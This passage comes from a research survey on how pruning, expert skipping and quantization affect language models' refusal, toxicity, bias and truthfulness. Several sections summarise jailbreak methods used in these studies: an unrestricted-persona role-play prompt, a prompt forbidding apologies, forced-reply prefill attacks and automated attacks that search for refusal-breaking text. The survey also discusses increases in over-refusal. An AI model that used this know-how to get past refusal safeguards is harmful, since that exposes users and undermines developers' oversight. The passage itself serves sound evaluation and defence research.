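where c is the share of outputs that are coherent and t is the share of coherent outputs that are toxic. Suppose a model always writes coherently and 10 percent of its text is toxic. Pruning then turns 60 percent of its output into gibberish and makes 20 percent of the rest toxic. Measured toxicity is 0.4 × 20, or 8 percent, so the model looks safer although its readable text is twice as toxic.

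Results from the better pruning methods support this explanation. At 60 percent sparsity, Wanda left Llama-2-13B with a perplexity of 8.50, compared with 11.84 for magnitude pruning, and toxicity rose from 9.38 to 11.17 percent instead of falling. With SparseGPT, toxicity peaked at 11.73 percent. The true increase may be larger, because the original model's 9.38 percent looks too high. The 8-bit version, which should behave almost identically to the original, scored 7.44 percent.

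Perplexity can't be used to identify the models whose scores are unreliable. At 60 percent sparsity, Tülu-2-13B had a higher perplexity than Llama-2-13B, yet its negative regard rose almost sixfold. Fine-tuning had suppressed most of the disrespect in its output, and pruning apparently undid some of that before the text became incoherent. Studies of heavily pruned models therefore need to check whether each reply is coherent, as human raters did for 2-bit models in Kharinaev and colleagues' study, and then report toxicity among the coherent replies.

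### Fine-tuning before or after pruning

Developers can prune a model before or after fine-tuning it. Xu and colleagues tried both orders on Llama-2-7B, removing half its weights. MT-Bench scores are out of 10, and a BBQ bias score closer to zero means less bias.

| Order | MT-Bench | MMLU | TruthfulQA | BBQ accuracy | BBQ bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, not pruned | 5.93 | 48.8 | 57.7 | 66.6 | 0.17 |
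| Wanda, then fine-tuned | 5.25 | 39.6 | 35.9 | 63.5 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuned, then Wanda | 3.86 | 36.7 | 41.9 | 58.6 | 0.14 |
| SparseGPT, then fine-tuned | 5.18 | 41.5 | 36.5 | 65.1 | 0.15 |
| Fine-tuned, then SparseGPT | 4.12 | 39.6 | 57.5 | 56.6 | 0.14 |

Fine-tuning after pruning, rather than before, gave better conversation and slightly more knowledge but lower truthfulness. The model fine-tuned first and then pruned with SparseGPT kept almost all of its TruthfulQA score, while its MMLU score, corrected for guessing, fell by 39 percent. Pruning with Wanda did not preserve truthfulness in the same way, so the SparseGPT result may be specific to that one model.

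Bias was somewhat higher in the models fine-tuned after pruning than in those pruned after fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning increases this kind of bias, since Tülu 2 scores slightly worse than Llama 2 on some of the same tests before any pruning. But the models pruned last were also less accurate, so their lower bias could simply come from more guessing.

### Moderate pruning and resistance to jailbreaks

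Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) found in *Pruning for Protection* that light pruning can increase refusal. They applied Wanda to the attention layers of three 7-billion-parameter chat models: Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral. They wrote 225 harmful requests and put each into ten jailbreak prompts, one of which tells the model to play a forum user who has no restrictions. Llama 2 improved the most, and its refusal rate rose by an average of 8.5 percent across five categories of request. Its resistance peaked with 20 percent of the attention weights removed and fell below that of the unpruned model at 30 percent. Vicuna improved moderately, and Mistral, the least safe to begin with, hardly changed.

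Attention layers hold about a third of the weights in a model like this, so the pruning that worked best removed only 6 or 7 percent of all weights. That is less than the lowest pruning level in Xu and colleagues' experiments, at which almost nothing had changed. Removing 20 percent of the weights from every layer helped less than pruning attention alone.

Gibberish can't explain the gain in jailbreak resistance, because the judge counted irrelevant and incomplete answers as successful jailbreaks. Hasan and colleagues also reject the explanation that the pruned model resisted jailbreaks because it understood them less well, since its other abilities held up. At 20 percent sparsity, Llama 2's MMLU score fell only from 48.32 to 47.49, and its accuracy at finding answers in long documents from 52.19 to 51.97. In their printed example, the pruned model opens its reply with "KEVIN:", as instructed,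 before it refuses, so it evidently understood at least that part of the prompt.

Hasan and colleagues argue instead that pruning acts as a regularizer, making the model less dependent on accidental patterns in its training data. After pruning, more of the attention from the words of the harmful request went to one another and less to the surrounding jailbreak, and this measure also peaked at 20 percent. The pruned model also assigned higher perplexity to jailbreak prompts than the original did, although the two models assigned equal perplexity to the bare request. Hasan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that pruning helps the model detect unnatural text. But higher perplexity means worse prediction, so the result is equally consistent with the pruned model understanding jailbreaks less well.

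Over-refusal is another possible explanation, since pruning may have made the model more likely to refuse any request, including harmless ones. Hasan and colleagues describe no test of over-refusal, so they can't tell whether the model became better at recognizing harmful requests or just more cautious in general.

The gain is also hard to find outside their own prompts. When they put AdvBench requests into the same jailbreaks, the original Llama 2 refused 5,699 of 5,720 and the build with 20 percent sparsity refused 5,706. They also ran an automated attack that searches for text to get past refusal, using ten requests per build. It succeeded four times each on the original, the 20-percent build and the 40-percent build, but never on the 30-percent build. They report the 30-percent result as significant, with a p-value of 0.03, but a two-sided exact test on those counts gives about 0.09.

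Later work doesn't settle the matter. Von Rad and colleagues found that refusal dropped after Wanda pruning at 50 percent sparsity, far above the range where Hasan and colleagues saw a benefit.

### Which capabilities pruning removes first

Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) found in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* that the ability to follow unusual instructions is among the last that pruning removes. Losing it early might have protected pruned models from jailbreaks. They pruned base models from the OPT, LLaMA and Pythia families, with up to 33 billion parameters, and compared tasks that depend on stored facts with tasks that depend on the prompt. The table gives the highest sparsity at which OPT and LLaMA models pruned with SparseGPT lost no more than 5 percent of their average accuracy.

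| Task | Where the answer comes from | Highest sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, no documents | Memory | 30% |
| WebQuestions, no documents | Memory | 40% |
| TriviaQA, with documents | Memory or prompt | 50% |
| NaturalQuestions, with documents | Memory or prompt | 60% |
| Learning a linear classifier from examples | Prompt | 60% |
| Questions whose documents contradict known facts | Prompt | 70% |

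Answering from a document that contradicts what the model learned in training is the closest of these tasks to a jailbreak, since the model has to follow the prompt over its training. If a model can still do this after 70 percent of its weights are removed, losing that ability is probably not why it refuses more when only a few percent are gone. The comparison is loose, however, because copying a false answer from a document is much easier than playing a role.

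Jin and colleagues found the same order when they compared separately trained models of different sizes, so fact recall seems to need more parameters whether a model is pruned or trained small. This agrees with the view that broad dispositions survive longer than stored facts, although Jin and colleagues tested no value-related behavior. The order fits less well with von Rad and colleagues' pruned Llama, which lost more mathematical ability than knowledge, even though a mathematics problem states everything the model needs to know except the method. Differences between the tasks may explain this, since those that Jin and colleagues used ask for one short answer, while a GSM8K solution takes many steps. Multiple-choice exams such as MMLU also only require the model to recognize a fact, which it may still do after it can no longer recall the fact unaided.

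### Skipping experts in mixture-of-experts models

Many recent open models use mixture-of-experts layers, each of which contains dozens of small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Operators can speed up these models by using fewer experts per token. Unlike ordinary pruning, this keeps every expert in memory and available for other tokens.

*SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo et al., 2026) tested the effect on nine models with 7 to 57 billion parameters, 1 to 14 billion of them active for each token. The models kept about two thirds of their usual experts, a setting earlier work recommends because it has little effect on accuracy. Each model received 472 harmful requests, including versions inside a jailbreak that forbids apologies and disclaimers.

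Under that jailbreak, the share of requests that Qwen1.5-MoE answered harmfully rose from 46.6 to 65.0 percent. It rose by 9.5 points in OLMoE and 6.6 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, while MMLU fell by less than 2 points in all three. When two human annotators relabeled the Qwen1.5-MoE replies, the increase was 13.6 points, far above the largest net change between repeated runs of an unmodified model (2.75 points). With half its experts removed, OLMoE's increase reached 36 points. In these three models, then, pruning weakened refusal under attack well before it substantially reduced knowledge. But Moonlight and Qwen3 became safer, and the other four models showed no significant increase in harmful answers.

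The way a model weights its experts may explain part of the difference. Some models rescale the weights of the chosen experts to a fixed total, so the remaining experts make up for a missing one. In the others, dropping an expert weakens the combined output of the rest. All three harmed models are among the five that don't rescale, and none of the four that do became significantly more compliant under this jailbreak. The other two models that don't rescale weren't significantly harmed, so rescaling can't be the whole explanation. Refusal may also be located differently in each model. Marbut and Wheeler (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, found it unevenly distributed across the components of the three models they examined.

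Permanent removal may carry similar risks. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Szentmiklossy and colleagues in which static compression of mixture-of-experts models also reduced safety. They cite several other studies that disabled refusal by removing or altering a few experts chosen for their link to it.

The paper's most informative experiment restored the missing experts for only part of each reply. Using all the experts on the prompt and the first generated token cut the increase in harmful answers to 0.9 points. The proposed fix, SafeStart, uses all the experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens, then switches to the smaller number. On 889 new requests, using fewer experts throughout raised harmful compliance by 5.8 to 21.4 points in the three affected models, and SafeStart reduced that increase to between 0.6 and 2.6 points. These results strongly support the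 view that refusal depends on how a reply begins, since skipping experts later in the reply made little difference to whether the model refused.

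## Whether quantization does more than random noise of the same size

A 4-bit build may refuse less than its original because of the particular errors that rounding introduced, or because any disturbance of that size would have weakened refusal. Audits can't separate these possibilities because they compare each build only with the original. They would also need to test a copy of the original with random noise of the same size added to its weights. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) uses such copies to study when small models give wrong answers, and reasons that if the noise works as well as quantization, the effect is not specific to quantization.

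Gong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?*, ran this comparison for general language ability. They added artificial errors to the weights and activations of four models, matched in size to the errors of 8-bit quantization, and tested the models on predicting the last word of a passage. The artificial errors did about as much damage as quantization on two BLOOM models, and much more damage than quantization on two LLaMA models. It made little difference whether the errors followed a bell curve, followed a flat distribution, or had a fixed size and random signs. But errors proportional to the size of each value did the least harm, while errors concentrated on small values left the models almost unable to do the task. For general language ability, how the errors are spread across large and small values therefore matters as well as their overall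 size. Kaya asked whether the same holds for refusal.

### Labels that change without an effect

Individual refusal decisions aren't a reliable measure of change for comparing quantization with random noise. Kaya first tested 8-bit versions of three chat models (Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B), which predicted reference text almost exactly as well as the originals. On 562 harmful requests, only 8, 35 and 7 percent of the 8-bit versions' replies matched the originals' token for token. A judge model gave the two versions' replies different labels for 9.6, 10.1 and 3.0 percent of the requests. Yet the overall rates of harmful replies changed by only +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 percentage points, all consistent with no change.

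Kaya's explanation is that many replies in this test could easily have received either label. A tiny change in the weights alters an early token, which can change the rest of the reply. In the clearest example, the 4-bit build of Llama, the label changed on 104 of the 562 requests, 52 in each direction, so the net change was zero. Two runs of the unquantized Llama with random sampling disagreed on about as many requests. A changed label is therefore not evidence that quantization had an effect. Kaya instead reports the net change in the rate over the same prompts, alongside the same figure for the 8-bit build.

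Some of the instability comes from the test setup. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen ran every prompt with five random seeds at temperature 0, where the seed should make no difference. Llama-3.1-8B gave five identical replies on only 73.4 percent of prompts, and Qwen2.5-7B on only 17.6 percent, probably because of small arithmetic differences when the software processed requests in batches. The judge also gave mixed labels to identical replies on 9 of the 154 prompts for which all five of Qwen's replies matched. Larsen also found that unstable decisions cluster where the norm is unclear. Of the requests for copyrighted text, 89 percent were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of 20 replies received the same label, while none of the self-harm requests were. A harmful-request set with many copyright prompts will probably show more flips under any compression method.

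In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland measured these background changes by counting how many of 2,400 decisions changed under each condition. They used two models from Cloudflare that choose among fixed options. An engine here is the program that runs the model, and a kernel is one of its low-level routines.

| What changed | 9-billion model | 27-billion model |
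|---|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, another engine | 0 to 20 | 0 to 22 |
| Engine, at 16 bits | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| Number of requests processed together | 8 | 15 |
| Kernel | 10 | 14 |
| Quantization to 8 bits | 21 and 51 | 25 and 39 |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 139 and 139 | 84 and 136 |

The milder of the two 8-bit formats changed barely more decisions than the noisiest restart, although restarting the engine it ran in changed none. The effect of restarting also varied, with three launches of the same 4-bit build of the larger model differing from one another by 4 to 22 decisions. Blagojevich and Sunderland recommend comparing a quantized build with its original in the same engine and repeating the quantized run after a restart. Their figures may understate the problem for refusal, because one changed token early in a free-text reply can alter everything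 after it.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya used two tests. The forced-reply test gave each model a harmful request and the start of a compliant reply, then measured whether the model continued it. Refusal is known to be weak in this situation, so further erosion should be easy to detect. In the other test, the models answered 400 jailbreak prompts normally. The table shows how the standard 4-bit builds differed from the originals, in percentage points. The last column covers harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak.

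| Model | Harmful continuation of a forced reply | Compliance with jailbreak prompts | Refusal of harmless jailbreak-style prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 | −2.3 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 | −10.3 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 | +3.8 | −8.6 |

Llama complied with 45.0 percent of the jailbreak prompts at 16 bits and 34.8 percent at 4 bits. The 4-bit build refused 54 of the 180 prompts that the 16-bit build answered, and answered 13 of the 220 that it refused. If quantization were equally likely to change a response in either direction, a split that uneven would occur about once in two million times. Compliance did not change significantly at 8 bits. Kaya had first noticed the effect on 200 other prompts, where compliance fell by 14.5 points, and then predicted that it would also fall on the new ones.

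After quantization, Llama also refused 15.2 percent of the harmless jailbreak-style requests, up from 9.5 percent, while its refusals of plainly worded safe requests stayed the same. Quantization seems to have made the model more likely to refuse requests written in a jailbreak style, and did not make it better at recognizing harm. The evidence for the rise in over-refusal is weaker than the evidence for the fall in compliance, because it comes from 22 changed decisions in a comparison Kaya had not planned in advance.

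Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful replies more often at 4 bits than at 16, but only when its reply had been started for it. According to the judge, it then continued into harmful content on 18.0 percent of requests at 16 bits and 24.2 percent at 4 bits, an increase of 6.2 points. Kaya also labeled 400 pairs of replies from the three models by hand, without knowing which build had written each reply, and found an increase of 19.4 points for Qwen. The two estimates differ mostly because Kaya capped replies at 128 tokens, and many reached the cap just after they had begun to comply. Kaya counted those as harmful, while the judge usually counted only replies that already contained the harmful content.

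The larger figure is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 6.0 to 33.4 points. Kaya labeled all 101 Qwen pairs in which the judge rated the two builds' replies differently. Only the 4-bit reply was harmful in 34 of them and only the original model's in 9, which accounts for about 4 points. Most of the other 15 points presumably come from a sample of 25 pairs, drawn from the 393 in which the judge had found no harm. Each sampled pair represents almost 16, so about five of them would be enough to account for this. The direction of the shift is more certain, because Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, also found a shift in that direction, of 11.0 points.

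Kaya found no significant shift for Qwen3-4B in either main test, but the other results suggest it may have become more compliant. Its compliance rose by 3.8 points on SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, with a confidence interval that excludes zero, and it refused far fewer of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts.

General damage to the models does not explain these results. Kaya measured this damage as the loss of log-likelihood on the original model's own replies to harmless prompts. At 4 bits, Llama's loss was the smallest of the three models, equivalent to a 4 percent rise in perplexity, but Llama had the largest shift on jailbreak prompts. MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, did the most damage to Qwen2.5-3B but did not change its forced-reply behavior.

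### Copies with altered rounding errors

To find out what determined the direction of the two shifts, Kaya extracted the rounding error of every quantized weight and built 16-bit model copies with altered versions of these errors. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) uses nearly the same controls to study a preference that student models had picked up in training. The table illustrates the controls with the four weights used earlier to explain rounding. The errors have the same overall size (the square root of the sum of their squares) in every row except the first and last.

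| Copy | Errors | Resulting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.70, −0.32, 0.18, 0.04 |
| Real 4-bit rounding | 0, +0.02, +0.02, −0.04 | 0.70, −0.30, 0.20, 0 |
| Mirror | 0, −0.02, −0.02, +0.04 | 0.70, −0.34, 0.16, 0.08 |
| Shuffled | −0.04, 0, +0.02, +0.02 | 0.66, −0.32, 0.20, 0.06 |
| Gaussian | +0.03, −0.03, +0.02, −0.014 | 0.73, −0.35, 0.20, 0.026 |
| Half size | 0, +0.01, +0.01, −0.02 | 0.70, −0.31, 0.19, 0.02 |

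The shuffled copies keep exactly the same errors within each group of 64 weights but assign them to different weights. The Gaussian copies replace them with random noise. If any disturbance of this size pushed Llama toward refusal, all of these copies should refuse more. Kaya made three shuffled and three Gaussian copies for each shift, with these results in percentage points:

| Copy | Qwen2.5-3B, forced reply | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
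|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Real error added to 16-bit weights | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Mirror | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The six random copies average +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama, both consistent with zero. Reversing the real rounding error reversed the estimated shift, and enlarging the error increased it. Kaya concludes that the direction of each shift depends on the specific rounding error rather than on how the model responds to disturbance in general.

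The real build and its mirror also show how much of a shift depends on the error's sign:

part that reverses with the error = (real − mirror) / 2

part that does not = (real + mirror) / 2

For Llama, the two parts are (−10.3 − 3.7) / 2 = −7.0 points and (−10.3 + 3.7) / 2 = −3.3 points, so up to a third of its shift could occur regardless of the errors' direction. For Qwen, the two parts are +4.6 and +1.6 points.

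An approximation explains most of this pattern. When the errors are small, a model's margin on a prompt changes by roughly the sum, over all weights, of each weight's error times the margin's sensitivity to that weight. Reversing the sign of every error reverses the sign of the sum, and halving every error halves it. Shuffling the errors gives a different sum, which is about as likely to be positive as negative. The average of the sum over many prompts is the constant shift *b* that the margin model must include in addition to its random noise.

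The same reasoning suggests why perplexity can miss a change in refusal. As Llama's error grew from half size to full size to double size, its compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8, 10.3 and 17.8 points, less than doubling at each step. Its loss of log-likelihood per token rose much more steeply, from 0.005 to 0.038 to 0.224. The half-size error raised perplexity by only about 0.5 percent, even though it lowered compliance by 5.8 points. No real quantizer produces a copy with half-size error, but this result shows that a model can pass a perplexity check after its refusal behavior has changed.

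These results don't show that rounding changes refusal more than random errors usually do. A random copy's sum averages zero over many draws, but a single draw can be far from zero. One Gaussian copy of Llama complied with 6.5 points more jailbreak prompts, and one shuffled copy complied with 7.3 points fewer. Both shifts were statistically significant. The shifts of the six Llama copies have a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the real build is only about 1.8 standard deviations from their average. For Qwen, the distance is larger, at about 2.8 standard deviations. Kaya's confidence intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for the small number of random copies. Kaya also ran the full set of controls only where the real build had already shown a shift, which favors unusually large shifts.

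Llama may also have a stronger general tendency to refuse than Kaya's verdict suggests. All three shuffled copies moved in the same direction as the real build, by about half as much on average. The MXFP4 build lowered compliance by 16.0 points, although its errors are almost unrelated to those of the standard build (median cosine similarity of 0.07, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means unrelated). If the direction depended only on the exact pattern of errors, this agreement would be a coincidence. Settling this would take many more random copies.

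### Noise in the activations

Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, found that random noise makes models give more harmful replies, which seems to contradict the near-zero average of Kaya's random copies. They added fresh Gaussian noise to the activations at every layer while the models answered harmful requests. At the strongest noise tested, the share of harmful replies rose from 1 to 31 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, from 5 to 31 percent in Gemma-2B and from 2 to 16 percent in Gemma-2-27B.

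The ceiling effect can explain much of the difference, since these models refused nearly every harmful request before the noise was added. Kaya's Llama already complied with 45 percent of the jailbreak prompts, so changes in both directions could cancel. Another of Shahani and Scheutz's models, Yi-1.5-6B, fits this explanation, since it gave harmful replies to 30 percent of requests without noise and to only about 35 percent with it.

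Shahani and Scheutz also did not match their noise to the error of any quantizer. For each model, they searched for noise strong enough to change the results clearly but weak enough to leave the text readable. The strongest setting ranged from 0.0035 for Qwen2-7B to 1.0 for Gemma-2-27B. The results therefore show how refusal fails under substantial noise, not how much refusal 4-bit rounding removes. The same limit applies to the weight noise in *Aligned but Fragile* (2026), which tests a way of training models to withstand such disturbances.

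Qwen2.5-7B was an exception. As the noise increased, it went from coherent refusals to incoherent text without giving readable harmful answers in between. Shahani and Scheutz suggest that reinforcement learning had embedded its safety training more deeply. They did not test this, and Qwen2.5 differs from the older Qwen2 in other ways, including more than twice as much pretraining text.

Shahani and Scheutz's figures suggest that mathematical reasoning fails before refusal does as noise increases, although they report that step-by-step reasoning stayed largely intact. They tested reasoning on 15 competition mathematics problems with a distilled model built on Llama-3.1-8B. The distilled model solved 4 problems without noise and an average of 1.8 at a noise level of 0.007. At the same level, the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B still gave harmful replies to under 2 percent of requests. The comparison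 is limited because it involves two different models and very few problems.

### Movement along the refusal direction

Measuring a model's activations might reveal a harmful build without behavioral tests. Arditi and colleagues earlier found that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in their activations, along which refused and accepted requests differ. Kaya measured how far each build's activations lay along that direction just before it began or continued its reply. A lower value should mean less refusal.

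The real rounding error moved the value in the expected direction for both models. Qwen2.5-3B's value fell by 0.80 in the forced-reply test and Llama's rose by 0.13 on the jailbreak prompts, while the mirror copies' values moved the opposite way. But similar shifts also occurred without a significant change in behavior. The value fell by 0.66 in one Gaussian copy of Qwen and by 0.61 in the MXFP4 build, and neither became significantly more harmful. The value for the standard 4-bit build of Qwen moved by 1.42 on the jailbreak prompts, but its compliance there did not change significantly. Llama with twice the real error had the largest change in behavior, but its value moved opposite to the expected direction.

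Across all the builds in each test, the correlation between the internal change and the change in compliance was −0.44 for Qwen, which is not significant, and −0.54 for Llama, which is barely significant. The direction is evidently related to refusal, but measuring it can't replace testing each build's behavior.

### Why audits of the same model can disagree

Different quantizers leave different errors in the same weights, even at the same number of bits. Kaya's AWQ build of Qwen2.5-3B shifted by 4.8 points in the forced-reply test, about as much as the standard build, but the AWQ build of Llama did not reproduce Llama's shift. The GPTQ build of Llama complied with jailbreak prompts 5.2 points less often. Neither model's Q4_K_M build, which Kaya ran in llama.cpp, shifted significantly. More bits can't explain why Qwen's Q4_K_M build didn't shift significantly, because another build with the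 same 5 bits per weight shifted by 4.1 points.

Opposite findings about one model can therefore both be correct. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2-3B refused 21 to 23 points less than the original, while Kaya's AWQ and GPTQ builds of the same model showed no loss of refusal. Two builds made with the same method can have different rounding errors if their makers used different calibration text, settings or software. The studies also used different prompts, and Kadadekar counted refusals by searching for phrases, so differences in rounding error may not explain the whole disagreement. Both studies found that Q4_K_M changed refusal little.

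Kaya tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, but tried the altered errors thoroughly on only two of them. Apart from a few checks, each build gave one reply per prompt at temperature 0. Kaya was the only human annotator and labeled replies only from the forced-reply test. The likelihood measure favors the original model because it uses that model's own replies as the reference text. Kaya ran no test of knowledge or reasoning, so the study can show that refusal changed while likelihood barely did, but not whether refusal changed before knowledge or reasoning did.

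## Bias, truthfulness and stated opinions in compressed models

Stereotyping, truthfulness and political opinion are harder to observe than refusals, which a judge can count. Researchers can give a model multiple-choice questions, compare the probabilities it assigns to two sentences, grade its free-form answers, or look for a signal in its activations. The same compressed model can score well by one of these methods and badly by another.

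### Ranked sentences, listed answers and free text

Different evaluation methods can give very different results for the same compressed model. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) covers three chat models compressed with five methods. Under 8-bit SmoothQuant, Gemma-7B wrote only invalid or irrelevant replies, and its share of safe replies to harmful English prompts fell from 92.9 percent to zero. Yet its StereoSet results barely changed, with a stereotype score of 49.7, where 50 is ideal, and a combined score for bias and language ability that fell only from 66.8 to 65.8. StereoSet only tests how a model ranks supplied sentences, so it could not show that Gemma-7B had stopped writing usable text.

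4-bit GPTQ cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, from 76.5 to 34.7 percent. But when the model wrote its own replies to 939 instructions that it should refuse, quantization raised the share of harmful replies only from 6.1 to 6.7 percent. Quantization apparently made the model worse at choosing among listed options without making it much more harmful.

Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, compared answers chosen from a list with free text, mainly using builds of Qwen3.6-27B that ranged from 16 bits per weight down to about 1. Ferrara calculated each build's average bits per weight from its file, and a build labeled 2-bit averaged 2.79. In the free-text test, the model answered open-ended requests that left room for a stereotype, in eight languages, and a judge model marked whether each answer endorsed one. The table gives percentages, with a dash where Ferrara ran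 no test. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of MMLU.

| Measure | 16 bits | 5.2 bits | 2.8 bits | 1.1 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | 97.9 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 97.7 |
| Refusal of harmless requests | 33.2 | 33.0 | 33.4 | 34.0 |
| Correct answers on ambiguous BBQ | 97.2 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 96.8 |
| MMLU-Redux | 94.7 | 95.2 | 93.4 | 87.7 |
| GSM8K | 98.7 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 96.7 |
| Stereotypes in free text, Qwen judge | – | 4.2 | 5.3 | 7.8 |
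| The same, with reasoning first | – | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Stereotypes in free text, Claude judge | – | 23.8 | 26.7 | 26.6 |

Refusal rates and scores on the BBQ bias benchmark hardly changed, even at about 1 bit. With a small Qwen model as the first judge, the measured rate of stereotypes in free text nearly doubled as precision fell from 5.2 bits to 1.1. With Claude Sonnet 5, a model from a different developer, as the judge, the rate was much higher at every precision but stayed roughly flat. Ferrara therefore calls the upward trend provisional.

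There are good reasons to trust the second judge more. On a smaller set of 160 answers, Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 85 percent of the time, while the Qwen judge's scores were uncorrelated with either. An independent judge graded the 48 answers from the 1-bit build that the Qwen judge had flagged, and found no biased content in 10 and a clear generalization about a group in 33. The Qwen judge seems to have missed most of the stereotypes and flagged some harmless answers.

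Ferrara's study can't show that compression made free-text answers more biased, because it has no free-text score for the 16-bit model. Ferrara nonetheless concludes that a quantized model can pass every standard check and still reach users "markedly more biased". A smaller test of five other model families suggests that much of the bias was already there. In Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, the Qwen judge found stereotypes in 9.4 percent of answers at 8 bits, 8.1 percent at 4 and 10.0 percent at 2, and in every family the difference between 8 and 2 bits was within the margin of error. The main experiment does show that a model can answer 97 percent of BBQ correctly and still endorse a stereotype in about a quarter of its free-text answers.

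Reasoning before answering halved the rate of stereotype endorsement on Qwen, but not on Gemma-4-31B. At 4.9 bits, the Gemma build endorsed stereotypes in 18 of 480 answers both with and without reasoning. Claude's ratings of Gemma's free text rose from 27.6 percent at 4.9 bits to 31.7 percent at 2.2 bits. Ferrara regards this result as pointing in the same direction but underpowered.

Ferrara uses the margin model to explain the contrast between the tests. Developers train models directly to refuse harmful requests and to choose the unbiased option, so those decisions should have wide margins. They don't specifically train models not to volunteer a stereotype in the middle of an essay, so that margin should be narrow. Ferrara did not measure any margins, though, and three points on a curve can't confirm the margin model's form. Ferrara also blames calibration text that contains nothing about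 bias, but Chang and colleagues' results count against that explanation.

### Fewer "unknown" answers

BBQ scores fall in smaller models. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters) on 12,148 ambiguous BBQ questions. They ran each model at 16, 8, 6, 4 and 3 bits and asked every question five times. They then took the questions that never drew a stereotyped answer at 16 bits and counted how many drew at least one after compression.

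| Model | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% |

This count can only go up, because it covers questions to which the original model gave no stereotyped answers. Asking the original model the same questions five more times would presumably produce a few as well. But the 8-bit builds indicate roughly how many to expect by chance, and at 4 bits the count is at least six times as high in every model. Stereotyped answers also became less common on questions where the original had nearly always given them, falling from 96 to 71 percent at 3 bits.

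Rath and Maliakkal's averages support their claim that compressed models lose the ability to withhold judgment, but not their claim that these models fall back on stereotypes learned in pretraining. The paper gives the rates for two of BBQ's three answer options, and the third can be calculated by subtraction.

| Answer chosen | 16-bit | 3-bit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 76.4% | 63.1% | −13.3 |
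| Stereotyped person | 17.5% | 24.2% | +6.7 |
| Other person | 6.1% | 12.7% | +6.6 |

The answers that moved away from "unknown" split evenly between the two people. If the models were falling back on stereotypes, most should have gone to the stereotyped person. Among answers that named someone, the stereotyped share fell from 74 to 66 percent. Compression seems to have made the models guess when they should have abstained. People in the stereotyped groups are still worse off, because the models now blame them more often. Rath and Maliakkal don't report how many replies their program failed to read at each precision, and these percentages exclude those replies.

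The margin model could explain why the answers of Ferrara's 27-billion-parameter model remained stable on the same kind of question. Before compression, that model answered "unknown" 97 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for these three models, so it probably had far fewer close decisions. Model size alone doesn't determine how stable the answers are. Mistral and Qwen2.5 are about the same size, but at 3 bits the share of previously unbiased answers that became stereotyped was about three times as high for Mistral.

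### Opposite shifts that cancel out

An average bias score can stay the same while the treatment of particular groups changes. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* covers three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters and 11 compression methods. One of its tests, WinoBias, uses sentences that link a male or female pronoun to an occupation. The score is the share of sentences for which the model gives the stereotyped version a higher probability.

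With OmniQuant at 3 bits, Llama-3.1-8B's preference for the stereotype rose by about 6 points in sentences with male pronouns and fell by about 4 in sentences with female ones. If there were 1,000 sentences of each kind and the original model preferred the stereotype in 600 of each, the compressed model would prefer it in 660 and 560. The total would rise from 1,200 to 1,220 out of 2,000. Most auditors would ignore that 1-point increase, but it hides a new 10-point gap between the two groups. Removing 15 percent of the layers produced shifts of about +7 and −9 points, which also nearly cancel.

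The two shifts may have a single cause. If compression made the model slightly favor "he" in all sentences, the score would rise where the stereotyped pronoun is "he" and fall where it is "she", even if the model's associations between gender and particular jobs had not changed.

Neither build had kept its general abilities intact. Llama's perplexity was 7.13 at full precision, 9.49 under 3-bit OmniQuant and 19.41 with 15 percent of the layers removed. The largest change for a single occupation came under 2:4 pruning with SparseGPT, which raised perplexity to 43.4. The preference for the stereotype in sentences about female secretaries fell from 71.9 to 18.8 percent, while the overall score fell by only 2.2 points. Those percentages match 23 and 6 sentences out of 32, and this case was selected as the most extreme among many occupations and builds, so chance probably inflated the change.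 These results are good evidence that averages hide changes, but they don't show that the changes appear before other damage.

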